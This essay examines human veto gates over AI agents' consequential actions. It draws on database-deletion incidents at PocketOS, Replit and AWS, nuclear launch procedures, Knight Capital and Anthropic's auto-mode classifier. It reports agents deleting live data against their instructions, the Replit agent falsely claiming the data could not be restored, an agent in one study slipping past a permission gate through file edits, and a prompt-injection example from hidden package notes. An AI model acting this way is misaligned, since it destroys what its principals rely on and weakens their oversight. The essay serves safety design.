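# Human vetoes over the consequential actions of automated agents, and what happens when the veto holder has other interests

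## What a veto gate is and when it can work

A veto gate holds back a consequential action until a second party has had the chance to refuse it. Banks use one when a large transfer needs a second signature, and constitutions use one when a bill needs the president's signature. Software companies have begun to build them around AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision, because these programs can now spend money and erase data on their own. It can be hard to tell whether a given gate protects anyone, because that depends a great deal on the person who holds the veto, including what she wants.

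Suppose a company's software agent is cleaning up the company's cloud storage and asks to delete a live production database that holds customer records. The deletion cannot start until an engineer approves it, and the company bears the loss if it is a mistake. The company is the *principal* because the agent acts on its behalf and the gate exists to protect its interests. The *agent* proposes the action and carries it out. Here the agent is software; a person in the same position would be an operator. The engineer is the *veto holder*. She works for the company but is a separate party, because she does not bear the loss, or at least not in the same amount.

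Something similar happened in April 2026 with nobody in the engineer's role. PocketOS, a small company with a rental management platform, was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, quoted in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, said the agent deleted the production database and its backups on 24 April with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a stored credential on the user's machine. It used the credential to send a delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send it instructions, and the command ran immediately.

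Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway had since recovered all the data and that the backups had only looked unavailable. Both accounts can be right if the loss was temporary.

The engineer in the database case can stop the agent from deleting the database, but she cannot make it archive the database or delete a different one. If the approval screen lets her edit the request, she has more than a veto. Political scientists have defined this power carefully because it is common in legislatures. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as any individual or collective decisionmaker "whose agreement is required for the change of the status quo".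 In Greece, only the parliament has to agree to a new law. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president all have to agree, unless two-thirds majorities in both chambers override the president. The status quo is whatever remains in place after a refusal, which here is the existing database.

Tsebelis also points out that people who like the status quo will like whatever blocks change, and people who dislike it will not. He calls this a tautology and says he is surprised at how often people ignore it. A veto over an agent's actions makes things safer only when the status quo is the safer option. Refusing to let an agent change a production database may preserve something worth keeping. But if the agent has found a forgotten copy of the customer records that anyone on the internet can read, refusing to let it act leaves those records exposed.

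Advice, stop buttons and audits resemble a veto gate but do different jobs. If the engineer writes "I wouldn't delete this" and the agent may still go ahead, she has only given advice. A stop button interrupts an action already under way. This suits a factory robot, but a single API call has no useful midpoint, and nine seconds leaves little time to notice a problem. An audit comes after the action. It can establish who did what and improve the next attempt, but it can't restore anything unless someone can reverse the action. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses "human oversight" to include intervening during execution and reversing faulty decisions. A veto gate is the part of oversight that comes before the action.

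An instruction to the agent is not a gate either. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported that the PocketOS agent had been told not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Fortune (2025) described an earlier case, based on the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's account, in which an agent on the development platform Replit wiped a live database during a declared "code and action freeze". The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. As far as these accounts show, the data in both cases depended on the agent following a rule, and nobody else had to approve the deletion.

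### What silence means

The distinction that matters most in the design of a gate is almost fifty years old. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and proposed a ten-level scale on which a person hands more and more of a task to a computer. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it. (At level 7 it does the whole job and tells the person afterwards, and the veto is gone.)

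Level 5 describes a *consent gate*, which blocks an action if the engineer doesn't answer, and Level 6 describes an *objection window*, which lets the action proceed if she doesn't answer. The two work almost the same way when she reads every request promptly.

Suppose the agent asks to delete the database at six on a Friday evening, after the engineer has gone home. With a consent gate, the database is still there on Monday, but with a 48-hour objection window, it is deleted on Sunday evening. If the database belongs to a former customer and the company has promised to erase it by Sunday, the company keeps its promise only with the objection window. An unanswered request is in effect refused at a consent gate and approved at an objection window, so a designer who chooses between them is also choosing which mistake an absent engineer will make. Tsebelis's definition fits the consent gate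 as it stands, but it fits the objection window only if failing to object counts as agreement.

When the PocketOS agent called Railway's API, Railway already had an objection window, but only for deletions made through the dashboard, the web page built for human users. A person who deleted a storage volume there had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API was immediate and could not be undone. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced a 48-hour window for API deletions too, and gave the incident as the reason. The window delays only the permanent erasure, so a customer may still suffer an outage in the meantime. Somebody also has to learn of the deletion before the window closes. PocketOS could hardly miss it, because its product depended on the data, but a company could easily miss the loss of an archive that it opens once a quarter. Sheridan and Verplank's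 level 6 requires the computer to inform the person, so an undo period without a notice falls short of that level.

### Two kinds of error, and which actions deserve a gate

A veto holder can make two kinds of error. A *false approval* lets through an action that the principal would have refused if fully informed, as when the engineer approves and the company loses a database it needed. A *false refusal* stops an action that the principal would have approved if fully informed, as when the engineer refuses and the company keeps storing data it had promised to erase. Whether the engineer is satisfied with her decision does not affect whether it counts as an error.

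A little arithmetic helps in deciding where a gate belongs. Let *q* be the chance that a proposed action is one the principal would refuse, *L* the loss if such an action goes ahead, and *d* the share of such actions that the veto holder stops. On average the gate saves *q* × *d* × *L* per request. It costs *c* in delay and attention, and it also costs the good actions it blocks. If the veto holder wrongly refuses a share *r* of those, each worth *B*, the gate is worth having when

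*q* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *r* × *B*.

Suppose one deletion request in 200 is bad, the engineer reviewing them catches 80% of the bad ones, and losing a production database costs $500,000. The gate then saves an average of $2,000 per request. It costs about $70 per request if the engineer's time costs $20 and she wrongly blocks one good deletion in twenty, at $1,000 each. For a scratch file whose loss would cost $50, the gate saves only 20 cents per request, which doesn't justify $20 of an engineer's time.

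Irreversibility matters because it raises *L*. If a 48-hour undo period reduces the disaster to an outage costing $5,000, the saving drops to $20 per request, which on these figures is less than the approval step costs. So a company that can either require permission for an action or make it undoable should often make it undoable. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach similarly, as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast.

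Harm to outsiders is a reason to have a gate, but a company will tend to give it too little weight. PocketOS's customers also suffered from the outage, and a company that counts only its own losses will set *L* too low. The two definitions of error also leave out this harm. If a company knowingly approves an action that benefits it at its customers' expense, this does not count as a false approval, because the principal got what it wanted. A gate meant to protect the customers needs a veto holder who answers to them or to someone acting for them.

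The formula also overstates how well gates work because it treats *d* as a constant. As people answer more requests, most of them harmless, they scrutinise each one less (*approval fatigue*), so a gate on scratch files can weaken the gate on the production database.

### Four conditions, removed one at a time

Most of the difficulty hides in *d*. Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, asked when a human overseer actually reduces risk, and answered with four conditions:

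- *Causal power*: the overseer can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world.
- *Epistemic access*: she has sufficient knowledge of her decision situation.
- *Self-control*: she can decide for any available course of action and follow through on it.
- *Fitting intentions*: her intentions suit her role, which for an overseer means that she wants to mitigate the risk while giving other legitimate interests their due.

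On their account, oversight is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. The first three together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Their argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiment to test it. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different amounts of each. The list therefore doesn't help estimate *d*, but it can help identify what a particular gate lacks, as the database case shows.

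Without causal power, a veto holder cannot stop an action by refusing it. An engineer might see that a request is a terrible idea and click "refuse", only for the agent to delete the database through some other route. Sterz and colleagues call a choice like hers a pseudo-option, and their examples include a stop button that does not work. The PocketOS incident shows how easily this can happen. The credential that the agent found gave access to everything in the customer's account, so an approval step in the dashboard would not have stopped a command sent straight to the API.

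An engineer who has the power to veto a command may still not know enough to judge it. The command that Abdelwahab published identifies the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so an engineer who saw nothing else could not have told a live database from a test copy. On Sterz and colleagues' account, she needs to know only enough to achieve her purpose. Here that means knowing which database it is, who depends on it and whether a usable backup exists.

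Self-control is the least obvious of the four. The engineer's refusal would take effect and her screen is clear, but she is at the end of a double shift and approves the action before she has taken in what she read. Sterz and colleagues say that sleep deprivation can undermine self-control, as can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Acting quickly is compatible with self-control, and they count reflexively slamming a stop button as self-controlled. Failures of self-control can be hard to distinguish from unsuitable intentions. They say the carelessness people learn around a reliable machine could be called either a failure of self-control or a case of intentions that no longer fit the job.

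Finally, the engineer may have all three and still decide badly because of her own interests. She may know that this is the production database and that the company will probably regret losing it, but approve the deletion because the storage bill comes out of her team's budget and her bonus depends on that budget. Or she may know that the deletion is right and overdue, but refuse it because she would be blamed for a bad deletion and never for a delay. Sterz and colleagues give a milder example from hiring, in which one manager has to prevent unfair selection and also invite only the strongest candidates, and the two duties conflict. They also point out that accountability can backfire, because an overseer who must file a report each time she overrides the system may stop overriding it.

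The law gives little help with this. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Sterz and colleagues found counterparts in the Act for the first three conditions but little direct equivalent for the fourth, because the Act regulates actions, not motives. They add that its penalties give a strong incentive to comply. It is also unclear how far the Act covers software agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that an agent does not necessarily count as high-risk, and they judge the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. Legislators have also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

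The fourth condition needs more analysis than the others because the usual repairs do not address it. A company can block ways around the gate, redesign the approval screen or hire a second shift, and each of these helps an engineer who wants what the company wants. If she wants something else, they help her pursue that instead. Better information, for example, lets her identify more accurately which deletions suit her budget. A self-interested approval also leaves the same log entry as an honest mistake.

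The damage she can do is also lopsided, because she can only block actions. If she approves everything, *d* is zero and the company is where it would have been with no gate, except that it has spent effort on asking and may be less careful elsewhere because it believes that someone is checking. Refusing for her own reasons, however, causes losses that would not have occurred without her. If the agent can anticipate what she will accept, her interests also begin to shape its requests, which gives an advantage to whoever chooses the proposal (*agenda power*).

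## Making a refusal binding

Whatever the engineer wants, her refusal protects the company only if the agent cannot delete the database without her approval. For that to hold, every way of taking the action has to require her approval. The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests or change the rules about which requests need approval. Each approval has to cover one exact action and lapse if that action changes. If the agent could use a series of small steps to do something it may not do in one, someone has to judge the steps by their total effect.

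The American procedures for launching nuclear weapons show how much work it can take to make a refusal binding. Their designers had to allow for an officer with full access who wanted to launch without an order, so they could not rely on anyone's good behaviour.

### Two keys and a coded lock

The Minuteman is a land-based nuclear missile that a crew of two officers launches from a control centre. The procedure runs as follows:

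1. A launch order arrives with an authorization code in it.
2. The officers open a safe that has two separate locks. Each officer can open only one of them.
3. They take out the sealed authenticators, envelopes that contain a verification code, and both officers check that it matches the code in the order.
4. Each officer puts a launch key into a slot on the control panel, and they turn the two keys at the same moment. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both.
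5. The crew of a second control centre verifies the code and turns its own keys.

A launch therefore takes four locks and four keys. An officer who objects can block it by not turning his key, without having to persuade or overpower his colleague. This is a very strict consent gate, since an officer who has fallen asleep also blocks the launch. The slots are too far apart for either man to approve on behalf of both, even if he ignores instructions. The Air Force also requires each officer to know the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorized step by the other.

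A two-person rule fails if both people agree to break it, and an army that captures a weapon may ignore the rule. Coded locks inside the weapons, called permissive action links, address both problems because nobody can arm a weapon without entering a code that a higher authority controls. Before these locks existed, each weapon was effectively controlled by the general whose command it belonged to. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 for all American nuclear weapons in Europe, where the host countries had partial control of the weapons and Washington considered some of those countries unstable.

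The designers also had to make the lock hard to bypass, so they placed parts of it deep inside the weapon. Later versions lock after a few wrong codes, and the most recent type, which uses a 12-digit code, also disables the weapon. The physicist Peter Zimmerman passed on a weapons designer's remark that bypassing one should be about as hard as taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory but no operational control over it, because the weapons depended on codes and command systems that Russia controlled. Similarly, a software company wants its agent to be able to work alongside the production database but not delete it.

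A lock like this fails if the people it constrains can choose the code. The lock on the Minuteman missiles was meant to restrain the commanders of Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran them. According to Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, the command feared that the codes would not be available in a crisis, so it set the code to eight zeros in every launch control centre, and until 1977 crews had to confirm the zeros as part of their checklists. If he was right, the commanders had in effect removed the lock. The Air Force later told a congressional committee that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. Both accounts could be true, because a code can stay in place for years without anyone using it to enable a missile.

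### Major Hering's question

All of this constrains only the people who carry out a launch order, not the person who gives it. Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training for Minuteman duty in late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president. He asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles "came from a sane president".

The Air Force took Hering out of training. When he could not get a satisfactory answer, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". At his hearing, the Air Force argued that an officer who carries out a launch order does not need to know whether the order is lawful. Hering answered that he did need to know, because he was a human being and his commission obliged him to do what was right for the country. The board ruled against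 him, and he left the service in 1975. General Russell Dougherty later said that Hering had always attached conditions to turning the key. Hering denied this and said he would have obeyed, though with a conflicted conscience.

The answer to his question was that he could not know. The code in the envelope shows that the order came from someone entitled to give it. Ron Rosenbaum, the journalist who publicised the case, pointed out that nothing in the procedure checks whether that person is sane, and that no second official in Washington has to agree. The two officers in the control centre can veto each other, but neither is supposed to be able to veto the president.

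Whether this is a flaw depends on the threat. A planner worried about a rogue crew will want the officers to check only the code, because officers who weigh the merits of an order may refuse a lawful one. But the same keys give no protection against a rogue president. Saying that an action "needs two people" therefore means little without saying whose mistakes the second person is there to catch.

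The same confusion between a genuine order and a sensible one also occurs in software. Railway's system could verify that the PocketOS agent's credential was valid, but nobody had the chance to ask whether deleting the volume was a good idea.

### When nobody can reach the veto holder

A safeguard that stops a rogue officer from acting without approval also prevents action when the veto holder cannot be reached. If only the president can release nuclear weapons, an enemy can achieve the same result as a refusal by killing him or cutting his communications. American presidents dealt with this by delegating some of the authority in advance. In 1957 President Eisenhower issued secret instructions that allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances if they could not reach him. Kennedy left the instructions in place, Johnson approved a similar version in 1964, and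 the government did not officially confirm the practice until 1998.

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the time, reported that communications between Washington and the Pacific Command in Hawaii regularly failed, so for part of every day the commander, Admiral Harry Felt, held the authority himself. Ellsberg also reported that Felt had passed it on to the next level of command on similar terms, and that some ships and bases at that level regularly lost contact with Hawaii. An exception meant for the destruction of Washington could therefore take effect because of a routine communications failure.

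A plan called Furtherance was more extreme. Until President Johnson approved changes to it in October 1968, it authorized an automatic full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack left the president dead or out of reach, regardless of which country was responsible or whether the attack was nuclear. The president's silence therefore counted as approval. The new version called for a limited response against the country responsible.

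The political scientist Peter Feaver told Congress in 2017 that delegating the authority in advance may frustrate an enemy who plans a first strike, but raises the risk that someone uses a weapon without authorization or in the confusion of battle. Naming a deputy avoids some of this risk if the deputy knows the job. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, observed in 1981 that most of the president's potential successors were "almost completely unacquainted" with nuclear command and control.

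A company faces a smaller version of this problem whenever its engineer goes on holiday, and it too can train a deputy. If it relies on an objection window instead, the engineer can block a request only when available to object, so anyone can get a dubious request through by sending it while the engineer is away.

### The software version

Programmers had gates of this kind well before they had AI agents. A team usually keeps the code its customers use on a main branch and does new work on separate branches. On GitHub, a widely used code-hosting service, the team can require that someone other than a change's author approve it before it enters the main branch. An optional setting cancels the approval if the author then adds new code. Without that setting, an author can get approval for a harmless change and then add a harmful one. Administrators can bypass these rules unless the team turns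 on another setting.

These details matter more once agents write the code. An agent that holds an administrator's credential may be able to switch the protection off. A two-person rule also needs a way to check that two people took part. If the agent proposes a change under its own account and the engineer who gave it the task approves the change under hers, the records show two parties, though only one person was involved. If the agent works through her account, a service that counts accounts will treat the agent's approval as hers.

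For actions other than code changes, cloud providers offer multi-party authorization. Amazon's version holds a protected operation, such as opening a vault of backups, until a set number of people from a designated team approve it. Each approval is tied to one identified person, and the request expires after a time. A third or fourth approver adds less if the approvers tend to make the same mistakes, and none of them helps if their screens show a different action from the one they are authorizing.

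Either arrangement does little if the agent can reach the same data some other way. The safest remedy is to give the agent a credential that cannot delete data, and to have a separate service hold the one that can and use it only after an approval. If the agent then misreads or ignores its instructions, the worst it can do is send a request. Somebody also has to find leftover credentials, like the one at PocketOS, before the agent does.

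Approving one exact action is also hard, because the same words can refer to different things. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts the story of a developer who told a coding agent to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The agent had to rebuild a test folder containing 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to other places on the disk, in this case his working files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the junctions and deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it may not be accurate, but the mechanism is ordinary. If the agent had first asked to clear out the test folder, a careful person might well have said yes. An approval that named the actual files, and lapsed if the list changed, would have given the developer a chance to object.

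A series of small steps can escape a veto even when each step is exactly what it appears to be. Suppose a company requires approval for any payment above $10,000. An agent that makes fifty payments of $9,000 has spent $450,000 without asking anyone. It may have had fifty invoices to pay and no intention of evading the rule. The company therefore also needs a limit on the running total, counted across every account and agent that can spend the same money. Deletions need a cumulative limit too, because an agent could delete a database a few rows at a time.

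### Instructions in place of a gate

In July 2025, an agent on the development platform Replit wiped the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur. Lemkin had declared a freeze and had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). He was in effect asking, in words, for a consent gate that the software did not provide.

SaaStr, the business community that Lemkin founded, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. In its account of the incident, it says that enforcing a real freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". SaaStr had also assumed that its development and live databases were separate. They were the same database, so the agent had direct access to live records whenever it worked on the app, and another warning would not have removed that access.

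The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it, Fortune reported. The false statement did no lasting harm, but an approver would be unwise to rely on an agent's claim about whether an action can be undone.

Replit's main remedy was to remove the agent's access. Tom's Hardware quoted its chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying the company had begun to separate development databases from production databases "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read a copy of the production database but cannot change the original. It can still change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and those changes reach the live data when the user publishes the app. Before applying them, Replit flags any that could remove data, lets the user test the app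 on a migrated copy, and requires the user's approval.

This is a real gate at the one place where the agent's work can affect live data. It covers production databases that Replit manages, but an app may instead use an outside database through a credential its owner added. Replit also warns that some apps may still have the old setup, in which development and production share one database. Replit promised a planning-only mode as well, in which the user can discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

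### An agent with its operator's permissions

Lemkin was working largely on his own. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, engineers normally need a colleague's approval to change live systems, but an agent was still involved in an outage there in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the account four people familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment. The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their users, with the same permissions, and in this case the engineers did not need a second person's approval.

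Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role "with broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default requests authorization before taking any action. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

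The two sides disagree about blame, but their accounts of how it happened are compatible. An engineer had more access than he should have had, and the agent used that access. There was no check between the operator and the live system, and Kiro's request for authorization would not have provided one. That request goes to the person using Kiro, who also configures which actions Kiro may take, so it checks only the agent.

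Amazon says it has since added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack noted that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer. It is also unclear whether the peer reviews each change or only approves access. Reviewing each change would tie the approval to one exact action, whereas approving access could let the engineer or his agent do several different things with it.

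In March 2026, reports described a stricter rule in Amazon's retail business. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, again drawing on the Financial Times, said that after a series of outages, junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document about the outages, and a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" had been removed from the later one.

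Amazon acknowledged that an AI tool had played a part in one of the retail incidents. The tool had drawn inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, and an engineer had followed it. Restricting the tool's permissions would not have prevented this, because the engineer made the changes himself with his own access. Only a review of those changes could have caught the error.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

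The costliest example of a missing second check predates these agents and involved no AI. Knight Capital was an American brokerage whose trades made up about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its automated order system went wrong, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

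The trouble began with a routine update to Knight's order router, the system that sends orders to the market. From 27 July, Knight installed new code in stages on the router's eight servers to prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, but a technician missed one server. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

The missed server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. On seven servers the flag started the new program, but on the eighth it started Power Peg,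 which no longer stopped when an order was filled.

When trading began, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. In about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of orders and made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, around 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. The eventual loss was roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran.

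Starting at about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's internal systems sent a group of employees 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, did not display the limits that applied, and could not stop an order. The technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

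No human veto holder could have approved 1,500 trades a second. The last chance for a person to refuse was the installation, a single action spread over several days, when a colleague could have checked all eight servers in a few minutes. The SEC concluded, in hindsight, that a "simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the whole episode. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on an engineer's blog, objects to reading the SEC's order as a post-mortem that explains how the accident happened. The objection has some force, since a second technician might also have missed the server. But the check would have been so quick, and the loss was so large, that the check would have been worth having even if it usually failed.

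Once the router was running, only an automatic limit could have acted in time. Knight had rules for single orders, including a limit on how far an order's price could stray from the market price. It also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but it had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those that had come in. One trading group already had an automatic shutdown that stopped certain strategies when losses passed a limit, but Knight had not built one for the router. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would take them past a preset total. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under that rule.

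## What the veto holder can see, and in how much time

An engineer with a binding veto can approve the wrong deletion even if she wants exactly what the company wants. She may not have read the request, or may have read it but been unable to tell what it would do. The best figures on how often this happens come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands on a programmer's own computer. In its original mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

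An approval rate of 97% is consistent with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if that many were harmless. Anthropic grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It is suspicious of the rate partly because users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual prompts. But users can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the gap may have little to do with danger. Measuring how many dangerous requests people approve requires deliberately planting some among the requests they review.

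Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier that Anthropic offers as a replacement for the prompts blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

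Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the post announcing the classifier as the new default. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so engineers protecting their company's database might do better than 13.6%, but nobody has run the same test on them.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That drop is approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the result, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands before they had much time to tire. They may have brought the habit from their own work, failed to understand the commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter. If so, rest breaks would at best bring the refusal rate back to 17%.

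Developers describe similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code doesn't catch every harmful action, since a command can delete a database without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and also approve more requests, but the finding gives little support to the idea that warning developers of the dangers will fix the problem.

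Other users skip some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Users may do this for reasons other than trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, and argues that a tool should not take them as evidence of what the user wants in future.

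### Handing the gate to a classifier

Anthropic's remedy, auto mode, gives the veto to software. Reading and searching files never needs approval, and neither does editing a file inside the project. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to a classifier, here a language model that decides whether the action may run. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about the action in a slower second pass before deciding whether to block it.

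The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. This keeps the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision, and keeps hostile text planted in a file from reaching it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

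In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records a later version that starts in auto mode on every plan. Actions still pass through a consent gate, because they wait for the classifier's approval. But the user's silence now counts as consent, so the agent keeps working while she is at lunch unless the classifier blocks an action.

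The classifier does not tire, which is its great advantage. In Anthropic's test, its block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. It also blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that it had allowed. A gate that required both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The classifier rarely refused wrongly, blocking 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff.

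Its record on real mistakes is weaker. Anthropic collected 52 cases of agents overstepping their instructions in actual sessions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Someone who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed that it may overwrite the project's history. Unlike the user, the classifier has to guess what the request was meant to allow. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a user who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

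*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of the gate on deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling stale jobs on a shared computer where other people's jobs had similar names. Most of the unsafe actions got through. The researchers warn against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their cases to sit right at the edge of what the user had authorised. They also found that when the usual command for a task was missing, the agent sometimes bypassed the gate by editing the file that listed the items, since edits inside the project skip the classifier. The agent was using the tool it had, much as the PocketOS agent used the credential it found, and was not trying to evade the gate.

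Evidence from real use is only suggestive. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the sessions were not a random sample, and the people who kept manual approval may have been doing different work.

In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), independent developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompting, but points out that an 89% block rate still lets 11% of dangerous commands run. He worries most about instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. His example is a software package whose setup notes tell the agent to fetch model files using a second package, which steals the user's data. He does not see how any version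 of auto mode would stop this, and he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

Handing over routine decisions can also leave a person less able to judge the ones she keeps. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing automated systems wears down the skills that oversight needs. It draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. An engineer who hears from an agent twice a day has also followed less of its work than one who approves every step, so she has less context for judging the hard cases. Much of the paper's evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

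### Attention as a limited budget

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns approval fatigue into a model. A filter scores each proposed action for risk, lets the low scores through and sends the rest to a human reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(*r*ₘᵢₙ, 1 − *s* × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

Here *C* is the number of requests she can handle before she starts to tire, *s* is how much reliability she loses with each request after that, and *r*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest her reliability can fall. Turan sets *s* at 0.02 and *r*ₘᵢₙ at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, but her chance of catching one falls to 50% at the 50th request and stays at 20% from the 65th onward.

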